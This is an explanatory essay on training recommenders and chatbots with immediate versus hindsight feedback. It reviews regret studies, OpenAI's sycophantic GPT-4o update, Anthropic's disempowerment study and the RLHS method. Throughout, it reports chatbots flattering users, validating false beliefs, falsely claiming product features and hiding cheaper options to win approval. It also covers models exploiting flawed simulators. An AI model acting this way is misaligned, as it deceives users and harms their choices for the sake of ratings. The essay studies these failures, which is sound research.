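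When participants opened a social media app to communicate, they regretted the session only slightly more if they drifted to something else. More than 60 percent of the screenshots from these sessions showed something other than communication. Average regret was 2.87 for sessions in which they only communicated and 3.02 for those in which they drifted, compared with 3.95 when they had set out to browse social media. Perhaps people regret scrolling less once they have answered a friend.

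The study fits the idea of an impulsive self that keeps going, but it can't show that recommendations cause regret. Tired or unhappy people may turn to recommended videos, and they might have regretted whatever they did that evening. Twelve of the 17 participants were women, and ten had a professional or doctoral degree. Participants could delete any session they wanted to keep private, and they may well have deleted some of the most regrettable ones. Being asked "why are you here" every time they opened an app may also have made them more thoughtful than usual.

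The labels are also rather coarse for a recommender. They suggest showing fewer recommended videos late in a long session, but they don't identify which recommendations people were glad to have found.

### Asking people what they would like to want

A platform could ask people in advance what they would ideally choose, rather than wait to see what they regret. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to build one recommender for actual preferences and another for ideal preferences, then tested both in an experiment with 6,488 new participants, including a control group that got a random article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems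 would have picked different articles.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

All participants had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, so the ratings don't come only from those who were keen on it. The experiment supports part of the story about two selves, since the system that got more clicks left people feeling less well served. The choice of question also matters, because a platform would have preferred the first recommender if it had asked "Did you enjoy this?" and the second if it had asked "Did this make you better off?", even though readers answered both questions in the same sitting.

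The experiment's main limitation is that participants rated a single article just after reading it, and nobody asked them again a month later. The ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Whether finance tips make readers better off depends on whether they follow the tips and how that turns out. Some readers may also have said that their time was well spent because they felt they ought to read about finance.

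In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter users' stated preferences, or what people say they want to see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

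Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement carries some information about what people want. But they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user said she most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisanship, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. People may later be grateful for having read an argument they did not want to see, but a survey taken on the spot cannot measure that. There may also have been few civil tweets from the other side to include, since the feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them supplied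 by the engagement algorithm.

Khambatta and colleagues show that people's aspirations differ from their clicks, and Milli and colleagues show that people's wishes about political content also differ from their clicks. Neither experiment shows which of these a person would endorse after living with the results.

### Why engagement stays in the formula

Platforms have decent reasons for keeping engagement signals. Every view generates some at no extra cost, and the models that predict survey answers depend on them. Users also spend less time on feeds without engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. On the chips model, that could mean that users escaped a feed that was hard to stop using or that they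 lost a good one. Khambatta and colleagues point out that current business models profit from engagement, so companies may resist a system that gets fewer clicks even if users would pay more for it, as the study's participants said they would.

Platforms have mostly added surveys to their engagement measures. YouTube's help page now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its system's two goals, with survey responses among many signals. In tests on more than 10 million people, Meta found that its survey model raised high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. The gain in ratings is partly to be expected, since the model was trained on the same survey. The gain in engagement suggests that matching people's interests can raise both use and satisfaction, at least over the length of the test.

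Retention, or whether people keep coming back, is the usual compromise between the company's interests and the user's. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The 2026 disclosures add only a little evidence. Meta reports better retention without saying by how much. In the 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large.

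A two-week test may be far too short to show how a change affects use in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality controls, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Companies typically test a new feature for a week or two before launching it, so they can easily keep clickbait and reject changes that would eventually increase use. This is the best argument for judging feeds by long-term value, which serves the company's interest as much as the user's.

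Two years of loyal use would not prove that people are glad they used an app. In the chips model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is good evidence that the visits are worthwhile. But Guo and colleagues' participants often opened social media out of habit, and one said of Instagram, "I don't even know why". If the impulsive self also opens the app, retention can reflect impulse, just as viewing time can. A long experiment could avoid this problem by periodically asking everyone in both groups, including those who left, how they feel about the time they spent.

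## Do chatbot users judge answers differently after acting on them?

Chatbot companies also collect most of their feedback right after the chatbot answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training rewards, and within days it had to withdraw the resulting model.

OpenAI released the model, an update to GPT-4o, on April 24 and 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which roughly means agreeing with people whether or not they are right. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

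In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

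An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10 percent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.72. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71, even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

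Before the update's release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The testers noticed the problem without living with the results of the model's advice, so detecting the flattery did not require hindsight. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody outside it can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem.

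OpenAI said on May 2 that it would test for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testers. None of these involves asking users again later. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". That could mean asking people weeks later whether the advice was any good. It could also mean checking whether they still use ChatGPT, and a sycophantic model might do very well on that measure.

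### Thumbs from people who had already acted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could disempower someone. A conversation flagged for this potential is not necessarily harmful. A doctor has the same potential over every patient, since she controls both the prescription and the explanation, but most patients are better off for having seen her.

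A Claude model read the transcripts and graded the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In severe cases, the chatbot agreed with users who believed that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them, or called users' partners "toxic". Some users had it write their messages to a love interest, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

The first column below comes from Anthropic's summary of the study. The second counts conversations in which the user's words suggested that the potential had become real.

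| Possible effect | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Borrowed value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(The last row is possible because the second count includes conversations with moderate potential.)

Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by looking at a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs up. The approval rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three effects. But it was well below the overall rate where users had apparently adopted a value judgment or acted on the chatbot's guidance and then regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to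 say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The definitions produce part of this apparent reversal, the kind hindsight labels are supposed to capture. The classifier counted an action only if the user had acted because of the chatbot and had also expressed regret or something close to it. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote for them, and 90 are delighted with the reply. The classifier counts only the other ten, who would naturally give fewer thumbs up. To learn how acting on advice changes people's opinion of it, researchers would have to include everyone who sent the message. The high and low ratings also come from different conversations, so the data don't show anyone changing their mind.

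The reversal did not occur for false beliefs, where the definition did not require regret. Users who had adopted a false belief still approved of their conversations more often than average. Some had acted on the belief by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, and most still held it. This is a problem for hindsight labels, and the definitions don't explain it away. The results of advice can correct a person's opinion only if she recognises them as bad and connects them with the advice. Someone who broke with her family because a chatbot wrongly confirmed her suspicion that they were spying on her may approve of its answer again a month later.

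Observational data like these have other weaknesses. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Users also choose whether to click thumbs up or down, and probably do so more often when a conversation went very well or very badly. Sharma and colleagues read each conversation in isolation, so they missed any regret that a user expressed to a friend or never expressed at all. They think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. The classifier is also not very precise. More than 95 percent of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

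High approval for these conversations does not necessarily produce a model that encourages them. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest, so the reward model did little to encourage or discourage disempowerment. It had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which fits OpenAI's account of a primary signal that limits the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

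### Asking the same people twice

To see whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to ask the same person about the same answer twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built to do this. Eight people used it for two weeks. When one of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about any of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a small window collected ratings from 1 to 5. If a related email arrived later, a second window showed the old conversation and collected new ratings. BITE recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both sets of ratings, 44 hours apart on average.

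| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five changes are for the worse, and 32 of the 40 changes in trust are downgrades. If 40 different people had each changed one rating at random, a split that uneven would occur about once in 5,500 tries. But eight people supplied all the ratings, so one sceptic who used a chatbot for homework every evening could account for many of the downgrades.

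The clarity row suggests that these figures come from very few people. All 29 changes were decreases, which would give a tiny p-value if each counted as separate evidence. The published p-value is 0.068, which is what the usual approximation for this test gives for four values that all fall. Gebreegziabher and colleagues probably averaged each person's ratings before testing them. That is the right method, but it means that perhaps four people produced the whole clarity result, and the trust result must also rest on a handful of people.

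The p-value of 0.045 for trust means that, if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur 4.5 percent of the time. With five separate tests, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. It is somewhat lower if the ratings are correlated, as trust and accuracy probably are. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.01 here, and none of the five results is close to that. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

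Even a reliable drop in ratings might have little to do with acting on the advice. An answer first rated five, the maximum, can only keep that rating or lose points. People's ratings also vary when they rate the same thing again, as they did on MovieLens. The study itself may have made people more critical. One participant reported that its constant questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with her. A group of users who answered the same questions again after two days, without an email prompting them, would have helped to separate these explanations.

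The email also doesn't prove that the user acted on the chatbot's answer, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues state. In their example, a student asks ChatGPT where to travel, books a trip and receives a confirmation. BITE cannot see the booking. It checks whether the email is on the same topic as the conversation and whether the two texts share enough words. The number of different words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either, must exceed 0.5. If each text contains 90 different words, they must share more than 60. An email that quotes the chatbot will pass this test more easily than a hotel's confirmation, and a teacher's reminder about unfinished homework might also pass. Cooking from a chatbot's recipe usually produces no email.

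The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and passed on the answer to colleagues with complete confidence. The participant lowered the rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and decided that the chatbot had been more accurate than it first seemed. Both participants learned something they could have checked on the first day. Homework accounted for 69 percent of the recorded conversations, so BITE provides much more evidence about factual checking than about living with a decision.

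### How people feel a few weeks later

A far larger study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), included a comparison group. It recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most were randomly assigned to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of the participants reported on their mood and well-being and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

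Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. The hobby group's rate suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily, or that chatbots give a lot of harmless advice. But even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent reported following the advice. If most people act on a chatbot's advice, their later judgments of it could be a huge source of labels.

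Receiving personal advice temporarily lowered people's well-being, but at the follow-up it was no better or worse than the hobby group's. Rewarding a model for the user's mood at the end of a conversation would therefore have steered it away from people's problems and towards their hobbies, without any lasting benefit to them.

Well-being is a result, and it can differ from regret in either direction. A woman who leaves her partner after talking to the chatbot may be miserable three weeks later and still be certain that she did the right thing. A man who took the chatbot's advice to stay in a dull job may feel fine but wish he had left. A well-being questionnaire measures only how they are, not whether they would choose differently. The group average also would not change if the advice helped as many people as it hurt. And a general question about someone's life is an imprecise way to judge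 one 20-minute conversation, much as general happiness was for judging an election result.

In the trial, discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o had no lasting advantage over talking to a chatbot about hobbies. This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the hobby group also talked to a friendly chatbot and often did what it suggested.

In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied whether personalisation affects how much people regret telling a chatbot personal things, rather than how much they regret acting on its advice. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information from a questionnaire the user had filled in, and others knew nothing about the user.

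### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

People might tire of flattery, in which case a company would only need to wait a little before asking for ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of longer use by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

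After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the other chatbots. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. No other chatbot overtook it on any of these measures. Over the three weeks, its users felt increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral chatbot, although neither chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

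But users of the sycophantic chatbot later reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison, and this perceived difference in understanding statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the effect. The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers preregistered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, random assignment makes the chatbot a much more plausible cause here than in the Claude data.

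A hindsight label might have missed the harm. A user who finds her friends a little disappointing this month has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, which always seems to understand her, and she might well give its advice full marks if asked to rate it again. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. So the wording of a later question could matter as much as the delay.

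### The missing comparison

The four main studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Opinion at the time | Later measure | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs | Thumbs from other users, after regret | No |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Ratings from 1 to 5 | The same ratings of the same answer | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ratings of the conversation | Well-being, advice followed | Yes |
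| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ratings of each session | Social satisfaction, preferred source of advice | Yes |

Together, these studies make it likely that people often act on a chatbot's advice and enjoy being agreed with, and that some later wish they had not listened. They don't show how often acting on an answer changes a person's opinion of it. The two randomised trials measured how people's lives were going, and the only study that asked people about the same answer more than once had eight participants and no comparison group.

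When a reward model is trained on comparisons, hindsight labels are worth waiting for only if they change which answer people rate higher. Even a large and reliable drop in ratings might not do that. For example, if people trusted every answer 0.4 points less after two days, the order of the answers would stay the same and the reward model would learn nothing new.

A trial of a chatbot for people getting over a breakup comes closer to testing this. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7 percent of those who talked to the chatbot reported a sudden insight that day, compared with 19.3 percent of a control group that only filled in a survey. A week later, the figures among those who replied were 55.7 and 22.8 percent, so the gap had shrunk from 42 points to 33. But people can feel they have had an insight without having received good advice, and filling in a survey is a weak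 comparison.

A proper test would randomly assign people with real problems to an agreeable chatbot or a more candid one and ask them to rate its answer immediately. Two weeks later, everyone would rate the same answer again, including those who had ignored it. If the agreeable chatbot got higher ratings at first and the more candid one got higher ratings later, that would be direct evidence that the timing of the label matters. Researchers could also encourage a random half of each group to try the advice, which would help separate the effect of acting on it from the effect of having two weeks to think. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues collected both immediate and later ratings from the same people, but they were choosing hypothetical televisions to meet someone else's requirements.

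## How can a language model be trained on simulated hindsight?

A follow-up survey takes weeks, and it can record regret only after somebody has acted on bad advice. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid both the delay and the ethical problem of letting people come to harm to collect training data. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what would happen after a conversation, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. They first presented the method at a machine learning conference in 2024 and published the full paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

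### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the theory behind RLHS, a person talks to a chatbot until step k and then acts on her own for N more steps. How well things go for her afterwards is the sum

U = γᵏ r(s_k, a_k; θ) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺ r(s_k+N, a_k+N; θ)

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is what she does, and θ stands for her preferences. The function r gives the value of that step to someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

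Liang and colleagues write the expected value of U at the end of the conversation as EU(s, z; θ), where s is the state of the world and z is her state of mind, including whatever the chatbot has led her to believe. Her state of mind matters because it determines what she will do next.

Someone who rates the chatbot on the spot doesn't know s, so she has to rely on her beliefs about it, b(s | z). Her rating then reflects the foresight value:

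foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

The hindsight value uses a simulator's beliefs, P(s), in place of hers:

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s)

The simulator must not read the conversation. Liang and colleagues suggest simply leaving it out of the simulator's prompt.

The chatbot's words can raise the foresight value by leading the person to a better choice or by making her expect more from whatever she chooses. Only better choices raise the hindsight value, because the chatbot's words cannot change the simulated outcome of a given choice.

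Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution and a shop has three televisions. Set A costs $1,000 and set B costs $800, and both have 8K. Set C costs $600 and does not. The scoring rule from the shopping experiment gives these results:

| What the shopper does | Score |
|---|---|
| Buys C | −1 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys A | 800/1,000 = 0.8 |
| Buys B | 1 |

The chatbot tells her that C has 8K, and she is 95 percent sure it does. If C did have 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable set and would score 1. Her foresight value for buying C is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Suppose the simulator, which is not given the chatbot's lie, assigns C a 10 percent chance of having 8K. The hindsight value is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80. A more persuasive chatbot that made her 99 percent sure would raise the foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.80.

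An honest recommendation of B, believed with the same 95 percent confidence, also has a foresight value of 0.90. The lie and the truth get the same score under this rule, and a shopper who likes saving $200 will probably prefer the lie.

### What the theorem covers

The appendix to the paper contains a theorem about how much hindsight a rater needs. It assumes that the value of each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, and that the rater compares two courses of events that began from the same information. It also assumes that she is "Boltzmann-rational". This means that she prefers the better one with probability σ(βD), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), D is the difference in total value, and β measures how consistently she chooses. (The Bradley–Terry formula is the case where β is 1.)

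If she sees only N steps of the future, the theorem puts this probability between σ(β(D − E)) and σ(β(D + E)), where

E = γᴺ⁺¹ × (maximum − minimum)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, β = 1, D = 1 and values between 0 and 1, a rater who saw the whole future would pick the better course 73 percent of the time. With 30 steps of hindsight, E is 0.38, so the rater would pick it between 65 and 80 percent of the time. With no hindsight, E is 9, and the probability could be almost anything. E shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step, so enough hindsight brings the probability as close to 73 percent as we like.

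This result concerns raters who see too little of the future, and Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0. But the rater in that case leaves the future out of her judgment, whereas the shopper has false beliefs about it, so the argument against immediate ratings rests more on the two definitions than on the theorem. The theorem also concerns the events that the rater is shown. If a simulator generated them, seeing more steps brings her closer to the right verdict on the simulated future, which may differ from the real one.

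### From conversation to training label

Liang and colleagues built three settings for their experiments: a shop, a restaurant guide and a catalogue of online courses. Each has ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. In every scenario the chatbot sees three options with prices and eight features, some of which are marked as not specified, and the customer has one requirement. The labels come from the following steps:

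1. **Conversation.** A language model playing the customer consults the chatbots of two competing stores about the options.
2. **Choice.** The simulated customer reasons about what it has heard and then picks option A, B or C, or none of them.
3. **Outcome.** The simulator reveals whether the chosen option meets the requirement. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the option it chose. With full hindsight (which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight), it also learns about the others.
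4. **Judgment.** The customer states which store gave the more satisfactory service.

The researchers left out the third step to produce labels of immediate approval. They collected 11,000 comparisons per setting, including 10,000 for training, and kept another 1,200 scenarios for testing. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the outcomes. Neither version used human ratings during training.

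The comparisons then train the chatbot by one of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) carries out the usual reinforcement learning step of RLHF in a series of small updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and writes no new answers. It takes each recorded pair and minimises

−log σ(β[log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the chatbot now gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are those it gave before training. (This β controls how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point.) The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the first doubles and the second halves, with β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.626.

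PPO weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the reward model is trained on labels based on simulated outcomes but takes only the prompt and the answer as input. A chatbot could still learn wording that the reward model scores too highly, even though that wording never left a simulated customer better off.

### Results with simulated customers

The table shows how Llama-2-7B did in the shop, with ratings converted back to the five-point scale.

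| Training | Simulator | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate approval | None | 4.90 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 3.70 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate approval | None | 4.94 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | The chatbot's own model | 3.98 | 0.12 |

The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that failed their requirement. They still gave the chatbot nearly five stars. PPO did more damage than DPO when the labels recorded immediate approval, as expected if stronger optimisation exploits a flawed measure more. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate approval also raised satisfaction and lowered the objective score, while training on hindsight raised the objective score.

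*Machine Bullshit* examined what the chatbots had learned to say. In that paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B before and after training on immediate approval. They varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
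| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers about the feature. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the model had largely stopped reporting its beliefs rather than become confused about the products. This supports the idea that immediate ratings reward a model for raising users' expectations. But it isn't an independent replication, because the team overlaps with the RLHS team and used the same trained models.

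A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can still mislead customers without being penalized. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. This purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81. But a customer who learns only that her dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain, so the label doesn't penalize the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method and warn that it may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. With full hindsight, ratings and scores rose together, but real customers mostly have only partial hindsight.

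Replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own model lowered the average score from 0.18 to 0.12, which is within the margin of error. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator need not be very accurate. But the outcome in these shops is whether a product has a listed feature, which is among the easiest outcomes to simulate.

Hindsight training in the shop also changed how Llama-3-8B behaved on unrelated tests. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average accuracy on the hallucination tasks was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate approval and 0.50 after training on hindsight. The version trained on hindsight refused 71 percent of requests for private email addresses, up from 62 percent before training, while the version trained on immediate approval refused 58 percent. Other gains were slight. On HaluEval, which asks whether a given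 text contains made-up information, accuracy on question answering rose from 0.57 to 0.58 with hindsight and fell to 0.50 with immediate approval. The main finding there is that immediate approval lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing between yes and no.

### Results with people

The two chatbots in the shopping experiment with 200 participants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate approval and the other on partial hindsight.

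| | Immediate approval | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were practically equal, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the better adviser. Learning the outcome did not lower ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot. Its first ratings also correlated with the objective score, while the other chatbot's showed no detectable correlation. Immediate approval may be a reasonable measure for an adviser that is already honest.

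The differences are too large to be explained by which participants happened to be chosen. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the significance tests treat every participant as a separate piece of evidence. The number of scenarios matters more than the number of participants for judging how the chatbot would do with other products. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained version was consistently better across the ten scenarios. If it was better in all ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 1,024.

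Participants chose their questions from a short menu, the chatbot's replies had been generated in advance, and half of the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes. The "outcome" was a message about a hypothetical purchase, so the later rating covers only the factual part of hindsight, not the experience of living with a purchase.

The researchers had a table of every product's features, and training the chatbot to agree with it might have worked as well as simulated hindsight. They compared hindsight only with immediate approval. Simulated hindsight would be most valuable for advice whose results nobody can look up, and the experiment didn't test any advice of that kind.

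### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to deceive, because the mistakes don't depend on what it tells the user. That is true in their setting, but honest advice can still be bad. Suppose the chatbot and the simulator learned from much the same text, and both wrongly predict that a certain herbal supplement cures insomnia. The chatbot recommends it, the simulated customer sleeps well, and the recommendation gets a good label. Correcting the error would require feedback from real customers who took the supplement and still couldn't sleep.

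Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose twenty remedies are equally good, and the simulator's rating of each is off by a random but fixed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A chatbot that learns which remedy produces the happiest simulated customers will settle on one that the simulator overrates, on average by about 0.56 points. This happens without the chatbot influencing the simulator, because training favours remedies that the simulator overrates.

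Training could also affect the simulator. In the RLHS experiments, the labels existed before training began, so the chatbot's updates could not alter them. But if developers repeated the process, using each new version of the chatbot to simulate outcomes for the next, a version that predicted overly optimistic outcomes for its own recommendations would generate better ratings for them. The method relies on the simulated outcomes being independent of the chatbot, and that independence would be lost. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains conversational agents against a simulated user, freezes the simulator while the agent learns.

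An agent can still learn the quirks of a frozen simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents against two versions of a simulated user, one with highly varied replies and one with nearly deterministic replies. The agent trained against the predictable user had a training reward that looked excellent, but its performance dropped when a different model played the user. The performance of the agent trained against the more varied user dropped much less. Developers of hindsight labels could take the same precaution by sampling several outcomes for each choice, preferably from different models.

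The independence argument also requires that advice affect the world only through a choice that the simulator can consider separately. A television is the same however the chatbot describes it. But some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied sent a love interest a message that Claude had written. The reaction depends on the message's exact words, so a simulator has to read them to predict it. The chatbot can then learn to write messages that the simulator rates highly. The same applies to lessons, business plans and conversations meant to comfort someone, which are a large part of what people use chatbots for.

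### Can a model stand in for the customer?

RLHS relies on a language model to choose and judge as a person would. Liang and colleagues tested this in ten scenarios. In each, 30 people dealt with two stores and said which they preferred. The model agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios, and 95 percent of its actions matched the participants'. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74 percent, and a majority vote doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed. Participants apparently stated their preferences without seeing any outcomes, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model simulates regret.

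Simulated customers may also rate chatbots too generously. They gave the chatbots trained on immediate approval about 4.9 stars, while real people gave one 3.74. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different Llama models, but other research has found the same tendency. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at once, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service too favourably, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 percent of the scale.

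If simulated customers overrated everything by the same amount, comparisons would not be affected, but they may overrate the particular failures that annoy people. If a simulated customer doesn't lower its rating for a wasted afternoon, the label will miss the regret it is supposed to record. A newer model won't necessarily fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

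Simulated people may also respond to advice in the wrong way. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students who held a particular misconception. They were almost as likely to correct their answer when the feedback didn't address that misconception as when it did. A tutor trained on such students would learn little about which explanations work, even if the simulator predicted everything else accurately.

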